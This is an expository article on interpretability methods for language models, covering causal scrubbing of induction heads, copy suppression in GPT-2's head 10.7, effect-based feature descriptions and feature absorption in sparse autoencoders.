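| Adding the average effect of the first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adding the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaving four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replacing three of those heads with a simple description | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

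In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three (for instance, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36). That makes sense if a head has to both find the right position and copy the right token, because damage to one input then ruins some results that would have been correct given the other inputs.

The first revision included a side effect of the first layer, where many heads attend partly to the current token and so change its vector in a regular way before it reaches the second layer. The induction heads had presumably adapted to these changes. The revision still took the first layer's attention patterns from the unrelated text, so nothing could depend on how those patterns vary with context. This raised the total to 62%.

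Next, the researchers let the queries and keys use the last three tokens instead of one. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match, and a longer match could make a head attend more strongly. The total rose to 76%.

The third revision concerned first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", one such head spreads its attention over all the earlier occurrences of "Democratic". Each copy has the same embedding, so the head produces the same result as if it attended only to the current token. But its attention pattern differs from text to text, and with a pattern taken from an unrelated text, it attends to the wrong words. When the researchers left three such heads and the previous-token head unchanged, the total reached 91%.

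They were happy with the number but not with the account, which says very little about what the four heads contribute. So they rewrote the output a of each of the three self-attending heads as

a = b + (a − b),

where b is the output the head would have if it attended only to the current token. They kept b and took the difference from the unrelated text. The total came to 86%. They preferred this account to the one that recovered 91% because it commits itself to a definite claim about the heads and survives a test that would have exposed a bad mistake. Almost all of the five lost points come from the keys, which went back to their earlier treatment.

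The remaining problem with the keys raises the X or X′ question again on a small scale, because the previous-token head doesn't always attend to the previous token. The apostrophe in "I've" can take up two tokens, and at "ve" the head partly skips them and attends to "I". After "a" or "an", it tends to attend two tokens back. These are mistakes if the head's job is to find the previous token, but they look more sensible if its job is to find the last token that helps predict what comes next, a reading Redwood's researchers didn't propose. They used a short list of quotation marks and small words to sort positions into typical and atypical, and allowed swaps of attention patterns only within each group. That brought the keys to 94% and the total to 89%, although they note that the rule is still clearly somewhat wrong because it treats different deviations alike.

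### Do the heads do induction badly?

Much of the simple account's shortfall, at 35%, was due to a mistake about how information reaches the heads. The fourth revision gained 51 points over the simple account. A better account of how information reaches the heads added 37 of them, and changing the job from matching one token to matching up to three added the other 14, though making the changes in a different order would divide the points differently. The heads could have been doing strict induction perfectly well while the test fed them vectors in the wrong form. The revisions therefore give little support to concluding from the 35% that the heads are poor at induction or that they mostly do something else.

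The 14 points are still good evidence for longer matching. A single repeated token is a weak sign that a passage is about to repeat, and two or three in a row are a much stronger sign. A head that responds weakly to one matching token and strongly to three would look unreliable if judged as a strict induction head, but its weak responses to single tokens would be appropriate.

There is less evidence here for fuzzier matching, such as matching a word with its synonym. One first-layer head attends from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party", which might help the induction heads match related words. But the queries lost only one point when the fourth revision removed such effects from them. The researchers chose tokens after which exact repetition helps, so the test could easily miss a use for looser matching elsewhere.

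GPT-2 small has two induction heads in its sixth layer, 5.1 and 5.5 (layers are numbered from zero), and people had wondered why a model would need so many heads that seem to do the same thing. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten latents most closely associated with each head. Those for 5.1 tended to fire where at least two tokens in a row had matched, while those for 5.5 mostly handled shorter matches. Someone who expected strict induction from both heads would score 5.1 lower, though it may be good at handling long matches. These results suggest that the heads divide the work, but they come from reading a few latents by eye and don't measure the division.

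Some of the duplication may be real, though. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found three previous-token heads in a two-layer model, each of which was enough on its own to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy. An explanation that names a single previous-token head would lose points in such a network even if it described that head's job correctly.

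### A second job, or a broader one

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, tested similar accounts on a model of the same design, but at every token of ordinary web text. They also used a stricter measure. Redwood's percentages compare average losses, so if scrubbing improves some predictions and spoils others, the two can cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead averaged the size of the change at each token, whichever way it went:

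proportion explained = 1 − (average size of the change under the explanation) / (average size of the change without the heads' real input).

In their example of cancellation, a text mentions the "Newport Folk" festival and later comes to "Newport" again. The intact model predicts "Folk" by induction, but the next word is "Jazz". With the heads partly disabled, the model predicts "Folk" less confidently and gets a lower loss. In an average, this lower loss would offset damage elsewhere, even though the explanation has failed to reproduce what the model does.

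Their version of the simple account explained 28.2%. Allowing for the first-layer heads' attention to their own token raised this to 48.6%, and allowing longer matches raised it to 55.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Redwood's because the tokens chosen, the measure and some details of the hypotheses differ, but the same revisions helped in both experiments.

To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at individual tokens where the explanation failed. Many were words, such as "Newport", that had already appeared in the text. One of the two induction heads, 1.5, seemed to raise the probability of earlier words even when the words before them didn't match the current text, which they call parroting. A word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, and this effect is stronger for some words than for others. The head can use this pattern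 by attending to earlier words in proportion to how often such words tend to recur.

The account based on longer matches left about 24% of the effect unexplained where induction helps, and 54% where repeating an earlier word helps for any reason. Letting head 1.5 use the identity of the earlier word itself raised the proportion explained over all tokens to 73.5%.

Under strict induction, every unmatched word that head 1.5 copies is an error. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe parroting as a distinct rule that the head follows alongside induction, which would give the head two jobs. The head could also have the single, broader job of predicting which earlier words will return. A matching passage would then be strong evidence that a word will return, and the word's earlier appearance alone would be weak evidence. The head adds both influences before it divides its attention, which fits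 either reading. In either case, "induction, done badly" is the wrong description, because the network uses the supposed errors to predict text.

None of this shows that the final explanation is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by majority vote among identical components. Any set containing a majority explains the output perfectly, so a researcher could leave out the rest without lowering the explanation's score. Their measure therefore tests whether the parts named in an explanation are sufficient, but it can't rule out that other parts do the same thing.

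### How much does an explanation have to recover?

In the 2023 dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, the argument about the French neuron began with a blunter claim from the Redwood side, that models have no induction heads if the term means heads whose behavior is well explained by "they do induction". An initial guess was that this explanation covers less than 1% of what goes on in such heads. The participants then considered replacing the heads with Python code that does strict induction and comparing the result with a baseline model in which the heads output their average. The Redwood side estimated that the code would recover 10–20% of the loss, which they thought agreed with their causal scrubbing results.

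That is lower than 35%, but the tests differ. In causal scrubbing, the real heads still run on whatever information the hypothesis lets through, and they may do something more sophisticated with it than strict induction, which the code can't. But researchers judge code only by its output, so a wrong account of the wiring doesn't lower its score. No one in the dialogue reports having run the experiment with code.

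Nanda expected the heads to do more than basic induction, with many variants such as matching longer passages, choosing between B and C when A has preceded both, and repairing words that the tokeniser has split awkwardly. As with the French neuron, he cited the heads only as evidence of structure. The Redwood side wanted to know how good an explanation had to be to be any use for safety, and Greenblatt's answer was about 99%.

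The argument for that figure rests on how easily a poor explanation can score well. Knowing basic grammar and common words already gets a model most of the way from a mean-ablated network to GPT-4, so GPT-2 small, a far weaker model, would "explain" most of GPT-4's performance on this scale. In an invented example, a predictor that knows only how often each word follows another has a loss of 6.00, a strong model has a loss of 2.00, and the model's weaker predecessor has 2.08. The predecessor then recovers

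(6.00 − 2.08) / (6.00 − 2.00) = 98%

of the strong model's advantage. An explanation that recovers 98% might therefore leave out everything the strong model can do and its predecessor can't, which is where one would expect new dangers to lie. The Redwood side thought that the real gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about this size, though they said the numbers needed checking.

Nanda called this compelling but didn't accept the 99% standard. He thought GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 largely in a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right, so an explanation that covered those places could be valuable. He also expected models to be large collections of dull heuristics that interact in complicated ways, which would make 99% almost impossible to reach. In the comments on the ryan_greenblatt and colleagues dialogue, the researcher John Wentworth called 99% a reasonable everyday standard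 and thought some uses might need far more. Rohin Shah replied that nobody reaches 99% with a meaningfully small explanation, even for a single piece of behaviour.

When choosing between two descriptions of a unit, how much an explanation fails to recover matters less than which inputs the shortfall comes from. If an explanation recovers 90% and the missing 10% is spread thinly over all kinds of text, the unit may well be doing X with some noise. If nearly all of the missing 10% comes from recipes, the explanation is probably missing something about recipes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly suggest that a large unexplained effect on a few inputs may come from a separate mechanism, which researchers should then study on its own.

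### When the replacement does the damage

Nanda also objected that a shortfall might have either of two causes. The unit might use a quite different algorithm, which he agreed would be a serious problem for the explanation, or the ablation might disrupt the model in unintended ways. Replacing a head's output with its average changes the overall size of the vector that later layers receive, and many of them rescale that vector before using it. An output taken from another text may bring in information that doesn't belong. One head may also partly cancel another, so that changing either upsets the balance. The Redwood side saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation could be wrong, but they were open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which would remove some of these effects.

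The self-attending heads in Redwood's own experiment were roughly this kind of case. Replacing their attention patterns with those from another text lowered the score by ten points, although variation in the patterns hardly affected what the heads normally output. The earlier account was false as a formal hypothesis because it treated the patterns as interchangeable, but it was no worse as a description of the job the induction heads do.

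Redwood's researchers used activations from unrelated texts because they distrusted the usual alternatives, setting a unit to zero or to its average. Either one gives later layers a value that may never have occurred in training, and can also hide the unit's importance. Suppose a model normally relies on one component but has learned to use a backup whenever that component outputs zero. Zeroing the component then does no harm, so the component looks useless. An activation from an unrelated text doesn't trigger the backup, so the model uses the wrong information and the loss rises.

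The choice of replacement can reverse a result. In an informal experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, a hobbyist looked for the attention head that drives a latent which fires on repeated words. Setting one head's output to zero cut the latent's activation by 57%, but setting it to its average raised the activation by 7%, so the claim that this head drives the latent depended on the method. The experiment covered a single layer, and nobody seems to have repeated it with borrowed activations.

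Sometimes two methods disagree because they test different claims. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model usually continues with a number. When they added random noise to the number in the input to one head, 5.6, the probability of a numerical continuation fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they substituted a different number, the probability barely changed, at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that a number comes before the hyphen, whichever number it is. A researcher who had tried only the noise might have concluded that the head represents quantities, but poorly.

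Replacement can therefore help a researcher choose between X and X′. The researcher picks pairs of inputs that are equivalent under X but not under X′, and swaps the unit's activations between them. For the French unit, each pair would be a French word followed by more French and a French word followed by English. If the swaps don't hurt the network's performance, X captures what matters for performance on those inputs. If they do, and swaps between inputs of the same kind don't, this is evidence for X′ that a general-purpose ablation couldn't provide.

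### The standards in use by 2026

Researchers have not agreed on a single method since the dialogue. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and repeats those experiments with averages. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that scores for a group of components can change substantially with the method of ablation. It therefore measures how much its results depend on the replacement and doesn't assume that one set of components will rank first under every method.

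Averages remain common. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) sets everything outside the proposed explanation to its average and calculates

faithfulness = (score with the explained parts − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated),

which has the same form as loss recovered. Each score is an average over many inputs, so errors in opposite directions can cancel here too. The paper adds a check for completeness, in which it ablates the explained parts and leaves the others running. If the explanation is complete, the model should do about as badly as it does with everything ablated. In the case of the majority vote, this would expose the voters that the explanation left out whenever they could still affect the result.

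*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained so that most of their weights are zero, which ought to make them easier to explain. It also relies on averages. Meeting even one of the conditions of causal scrubbing proved much harder in early attempts, although the paper holds that using averages sacrifices little. Its explanations are more faithful than earlier ones at the same level of detail but, by its own account, still far from fully faithful. If explanations of models built for the purpose don't pass causal scrubbing, we should expect an explanation of a head in an ordinary model to fall short too, and that shortfall is little evidence by itself about whether the head does its job badly.

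*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It divides a model's weights into components and labels each one as important or unimportant for a given input. The model should then give nearly the same output no matter which unimportant components are removed, wholly or partly. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method samples some at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible. If the effects of two components cancel, removing both might leave the output almost unchanged, but removing only one would show that they matter.

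*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team gave up the ambitious aim of fully reverse-engineering models and turned to problems on current models where they can test whether interpretability helps. This is close to what the Redwood side asked for in 2023, when they wanted researchers to measure usefulness and compare their methods with simpler ones. On this view, no fixed percentage of loss recovered makes an explanation good enough. "Does induction" may be good enough for predicting when a model will copy a name, but too crude for predicting what it will do with a translated sentence.

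## Was the unit judged by the wrong job?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", and the model preferred the right name to the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Yet two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10, consistently made the right name less likely, so at first sight they seem to work against the model.

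### Heads that lower the right name

Wang and colleagues compared "Mary" and "John" by their logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. They replaced what a head sends directly to the output with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. Doing this to head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". These heads attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to, so the researchers called them name movers. Doing it to 10.7 or 11.10 increased the lead. Those two heads also attend to names but lower the logits of those names, so the researchers called them negative name movers.

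If X is "helps the model find the right name", head 10.7 does worse than a head that does nothing. But a head that was merely bad at this job should get the direction right more often than 10.7 does. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time. For the negative heads, including 10.7, it was among the top five 98% of the time after the sign of their output was reversed, compared with 12% for an average head.

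Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model hedge. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose earlier layers give a repeated word a probability of 90%, with the other 10% on a single alternative, but the repeated word turns out to be right only 80% of the time. The average loss is

−(0.8 ln 0.9 + 0.2 ln 0.1) = 0.545.

If a head lowers the 90% to 80%, the average loss falls to

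−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.500.

The head makes the prediction worse four times out of five but still helps on average. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the name to copy was always the right one, so they could show only the harm such a head does.

The task still influences descriptions of the head. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 calls 10.7 a "subject suppressor". A subject suppressor would lower "John", which would help with the task, but Wang and colleagues found that 10.7 lowers "Mary".

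### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes head 10.7 as doing a job that has nothing to do with names. In the text "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. At the word "and", the head's query reflects that prediction and matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there. Its output at "and" then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". Without the head, the model predicts "love" as the next word.

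The same steps explain what head 10.7 does with the names. The name movers in the layer before it have already raised the score for "Mary", and "Mary" is in the text, so the head lowers that score. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing what the name movers pass to the head with their output on sentences about other people. The head then attended almost equally to the two names. This suggests that it lowers whatever the name movers have predicted, rather than depending on a separate calculation of the right answer.

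This also helps explain why the model's performance drops less than expected when researchers disable the name movers. Later heads make up for part of the loss, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to the two negative heads, which stop suppressing the name once the name movers no longer copy it. A head with a fixed tendency to lower the right name would keep lowering it.

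A third observation comes from repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no such sentences. On these sequences, head 10.7 lowers the logit that an induction head would raise, and does so more strongly than any other head in the model. Someone who saw only this test might call it an induction head with the wrong sign.

### Evidence from the weights and from ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues also checked the mechanism in the head's weights. Let e(t) be the vector that represents token t after the first layer's MLP, and let u(s) be the vector with which the model reads the logit of token s from its final state. If the head attends only to t, it changes the logit of s by

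u(s) · W_OV e(t),

up to a scaling factor, where the matrix W_OV turns what the head reads into what it writes. Copy suppression implies that the largest drop should come at s = t. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most.

A second matrix, W_QK, determines where the head attends. When the model is predicting token p, the match with an earlier token t is

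u(p) · W_QK e(t).

For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match for p was p itself. GPT-2 small uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, so this could also happen if the head attended to any token similar to the current one. McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with e(p) in place of u(p), as if p were the current word rather than the predicted one. The match was much weaker, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

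These calculations give the head one clean token at a time. To test the head on ordinary text, the researchers ablated it on web pages and sampled from the 5% of positions where this hurt the model most, which account for half of the head's benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head ran, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten words whose predictions the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions. For example, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head lowers the prediction of "Adobe", and the actual next word is "passwords".

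The sample is slightly biased toward copy suppression, because it contains only positions where the head helps. A broader check covered every pair of positions where the head gave at least 10% of its attention to an earlier token. In 78% of the pairs, that token was among the ten that the head lowered most.

Some exceptions to this X′ suggest how to improve it. In 42% of the pairs, the attended token was among the ten most lowered but wasn't the most lowered. In 90% of those, the most lowered token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or the same word capitalized. McDougall and colleagues therefore suspect that the head suppresses a word along with its variants. Many of the tokens it fails to suppress are function words such as "of" and "that". One "of" hardly makes another more likely, so earlier layers have little reason to copy it, and a head that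 suppresses copying would have little to suppress.

### How much does copy suppression explain?

To measure the fit, McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except copy suppression. At each position they kept what the head takes from an earlier token only if that token was among the 5% of earlier tokens that the model rated likeliest to come next. From this they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit, and they replaced everything else with averages. They then calculated

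effect explained = 1 − D₁ / D₀,

where D₁ is the average difference between the intact model's predictions and those of the model with the restricted head, and D₀ is the same difference when the head's whole direct effect is replaced with its average. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Unlike loss recovered, this doesn't let better predictions in one place offset worse ones elsewhere.

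The restricted head explained 76.9% of the effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most. Restricting only which tokens counted gave 95.2%, and restricting only what the head could write gave 81.1%.

But the test keeps the real head's attention strengths for the tokens that pass the filter, so the account specifies which words the head may suppress but not how much. A stricter version recalculates the head's attention using only the part of the query that represents the predicted word. In the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, Nanda, who supervised the work, said that this lowered the figure to 30–40%. The paper gives 25% for the simplest version, and 61% when variants of a word also count and the researchers fit two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary.

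The stricter versions leave the head's output alone, so their scores should be compared with 95.2%, and the drop to 25% is larger than it appears from the dialogue's figures. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the explanation that reaches 61% includes about 100,000 fitted numbers. These numbers helped on text the researchers had not used for fitting, so they aren't just a list of exceptions, but "suppresses copying" no longer fully states the explanation.

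### Is copy suppression the whole job?

Nanda cited the explanation of the head in the dialogue as the best example so far of one that covers everything a component does across ordinary text. The other side replied that 30–40% is not a complete explanation. For choosing between X and X′, it matters more whether the unexplained part comes from a second job or from a poor account of when the head does the job already identified.

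Most of the evidence points to timing. In the stricter test with the fitted numbers, 57 of 6,000 cases still differed substantially from the intact model. In 39 of those, the head attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than expected from ordinary text. This suggests the simplified query fails to recognise some copied names. Nanda said that, as far as he knew, the researchers had found no example where the head mattered for another reason, though they had looked at the cases where it helped most.

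In the sentences about Mary and John, the head's attention depended slightly more on the part of the name movers' output that doesn't represent the predicted name than on the part that does. McDougall and colleagues don't know what this other part represents. If it represented how reliable the prediction is, the head's job would be to suppress unreliable copies, and some suppression that looks erratic would be correct.

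That would bring back Wang and colleagues' idea of hedging. Most heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, and head 10.7 makes it less so, but McDougall and colleagues warn that this may be a by-product. Hedging alone is also too broad a description, because the head lowers the model's predictions of words already in the text, so this mechanism can't reduce an overconfident prediction of a new word.

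Other measurements make the 76.9% less impressive. Head 10.7 scored highest, but the same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so a score of 50% would mean little. Copy suppression explains 82% of the change in loss when gains and losses can cancel, but only 45% when we measure the size of the change at each token and ignore its direction. The head also makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, as do many other late heads, though the hedging example shows why this isn't necessarily a flaw.

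"Copy suppression" therefore describes the head far better than "pushes against the right name" does, and it fits the head's strongest effects well. It is harder to say whether the head does that job accurately, because the explanation doesn't predict how strongly the head should act in a given case.

### Descriptions by input and by effect

Wang and colleagues looked at what the head does to the output, but on too narrow a set of sentences. Automated descriptions, by contrast, usually draw on varied text but describe only what makes a unit fire. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a description also needs to cover what the unit does to the model's output.

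In one of the researchers' examples, a unit fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When they artificially raise its activation, which they call steering, the model produces words related to war. Together, these findings suggest that the unit promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". It would presumably miss most company reports and fire on arguments about culture wars, which would be errors for a detector of business text but not for a unit that promotes "war".

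Looking at the effect could also have helped with the invented French unit. If a researcher had found that the unit raises the logits of French words, "the next word will be French" would have been an obvious X′ to try before reading any exceptions.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe a unit's effect on the model's output. Vocabulary projection multiplies the direction that the unit adds to the model's vector by the vectors that produce the logits, which takes a single matrix multiplication. The highest and lowest results show which tokens' logits the unit would raise or lower most if it acted directly on the output. The other method measures the effect by running the model on 32 random passages with the unit fixed at a high activation and averaging the change in each token's logit. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a description.

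They compared these with descriptions based on the strongest inputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should make the unit fire and five that should not. A description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers steered the unit while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random units. Another language model picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

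These are the shares of descriptions that passed for sparse autoencoder latents in Google's Gemma-2-2B, trained on the vector that runs between layers:

| Description based on | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest inputs | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Measured change in logits | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three kinds of evidence, summarised together | 66.6% | 64.9% |
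| All three descriptions, one after another | 57.7% | 66.9% |

Input-based and effect-based descriptions are each better at predicting what they were based on, and combining them improves both kinds of prediction. But effect-based descriptions don't always do better on the output test. For latents in Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, descriptions from the strongest inputs passed it 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for vocabulary projection and 72.0% for the measured change.

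Both tests are also easy to pass. The input test requires only a higher average, so a description could pass while missing half the inputs that make the unit fire. The output test compares the unit with just two others, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy. This test also holds the unit at a high activation at every position, even where it would never normally fire. A unit that promotes "war" only after "trade" may behave differently when forced on after "I think".

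### How often do the two descriptions differ?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions of what activates a latent with descriptions of what it promotes, for 100 latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% the effect was a more general version of the input, as with a latent that fires on bird species and promotes words about birdwatching. In 13% the two had no clear relation. In the remaining 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together. One of these latents fires on political events and promotes days, weeks and months. Someone who judged it as a detector of politics might count it as wrong for staying inactive on political text where a date was unlikely to come next.

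For more than half of these latents, therefore, one couldn't infer the effect directly from the description of their inputs. That doesn't mean that adding the second description would remove half of all apparent errors. Nobody counted exceptions before and after adding it, and a more general effect need not explain any missed inputs.

Sometimes the description of the inputs is wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a latent that an automated description had linked to third-person singular verbs. Sentences written to fit that description failed to activate the latent. It fires on the word "Hates" in film titles, which explains the misses without looking at the latent's effect.

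A description of a latent's effects can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2 latents that seemed to do no job at all, because they had never fired on the text used by Neuronpedia. For each latent, they built 1,600 prompts from the tokens it was predicted to affect. Of the latents trained on the vector between layers, 62% fired on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1% of those trained on MLPs. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and a single token. These results show that the latents can fire, but with so many attempts, it would help to know how many would fire on random prompts.

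### When the effect depends on the context

A list of promoted tokens suits a unit that always pushes the output in the same direction. It would be a poor description of head 10.7, which lowers "love" in one text and "Adobe" in another. Averaged over many texts, its effect might not single out any word. The head's effect depends on how the text relates to the current prediction, which no fixed list can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also didn't distinguish between promoting and suppressing a concept, which is the most important distinction for describing this head.

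Even a latent with a fixed direction can have different effects in different contexts, because later layers process what it writes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removes a latent in many contexts and records how every logit changes in each. The changes may point the same way every time, vary along a few directions, or spread across many directions. In the last case, even a carefully written short label would leave much of the effect unexplained.

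*From Input to Output* (2026) finds that depth also matters, since vocabulary projection comes closer to the measured effect in deeper layers, where less processing remains. In the middle layers, neither the inputs nor the projection reliably predicts a latent's effect, so the paper's score for descriptions uses the changes observed when researchers intervene.

A measured effect can still depend on how the researcher obtained the unit. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) studied latents that each stand for one token, in six language models and three families of sparse autoencoder. Removing a latent lowered its token's logit. But in the same language model, a token could depend on its latent in one autoencoder family and have a local substitute in another.

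## When a sparse autoencoder latent misses cases, is the model or the tool at fault?

Unlike a neuron or an attention head, a latent isn't part of the model, and another autoencoder would have divided the same activations differently. So when a latent misses some of the cases its description covers, the model may not have registered those cases, or the autoencoder may have represented them in some other way.

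### How researchers train a sparse autoencoder

Researchers run the model on a large body of text and record the vector h at one place in the model for every token. The autoencoder's encoder then computes an activation for each latent,

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by the activation fᵢ and adds the results, usually with a constant vector c, to get a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

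loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than h has dimensions can reproduce h in countless ways, most of which a person couldn't interpret. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations, which also limits how many latents can be active at once.

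This loss doesn't measure what the model does with h or whether anyone can understand the latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary has a separate latent for every vector. Such a dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one latent active at a time, yet reveal nothing about the model.

A latent is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took no position on whether models are really made of such features or features are just a convenient description, but they did test some of these hypotheses. One latent fired on Arabic script, and removing it made their model worse at predicting Arabic text. Since the autoencoder's training had not used the model's predictions, this was independent evidence that the model uses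 something like the latent. They also found a similar latent in a second model trained from a different random start, and the two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91.

### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on the same small model. With 512 latents, one seemed to fire on all text in base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, three fired on base64. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on base64 that decodes into ordinary readable characters. This is the feature splitting that Greenblatt cited in the dispute over the French neuron.

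A researcher who saw only the larger dictionary might describe the first of the three latents as a base64 detector that misses the digits. "Letters in base64" is the better description. The model was the same throughout, so the misses appeared only because the dictionary grew.

A split can still follow a distinction that matters for the model's predictions, even though the dictionary's size determines whether that distinction appears as separate latents. When the digit latent fires, the model is less likely to predict another digit. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokeniser, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.

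Their Arabic latent had similar gaps. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. But in a random sample, the latent missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". It looks unreliable on its own, but another latent for Arabic script fired on exactly those five.

Splitting does some harm when the general latent disappears. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for full stops, commas and question marks. The model may still use the general concept, but the dictionary no longer has a latent for it. Its direction remains only as a shared component of the narrower latents' directions.

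### The latent that misses "short"

A more confusing case arises when the general latent remains but doesn't fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and studied it with the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear.

They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete in the same way. They recorded the model's vector at the new word and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the first letter from it. They then took published autoencoders for the same model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe's.

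None of the autoencoders' latents matched the probe. The letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in those with many.

Latent 6510 in one third-layer autoencoder seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, 1085, fired on "short" and variants such as "SHORT".

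Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 usually did, so it contributed about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction as 6510 usually would.

Chanin and colleagues used two ablations to test whether the model relied on that contribution. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. On "short", ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference far more than ablating any other latent did. When they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. Latent 1085, the latent for "short", had therefore been supplying the first letter as well as whatever else it represents about the word.

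To count such cases, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

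The researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by others and some they trained themselves on small Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the metric ignores cases where several latents share the missing information or the main latent fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to the position where the model answers.

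### Why the penalty favours the gap

To see why training produces these holes, suppose the model's vector for "short" is s + w, where s is a direction for "starts with S" and w is a direction for the word itself. For "sand", ignoring everything else about the word, the vector is just s. An autoencoder can represent the two words in either of these ways:

| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
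| Direction of the S latent | s | s |
| Direction of the "short" latent | w | w + s |
| Active on "sand" | S latent | S latent |
| Active on "short" | S latent and "short" latent | "short" latent |

Both reconstruct both words perfectly, but absorption needs only one active latent for "short". The saving occurs every time the word appears.

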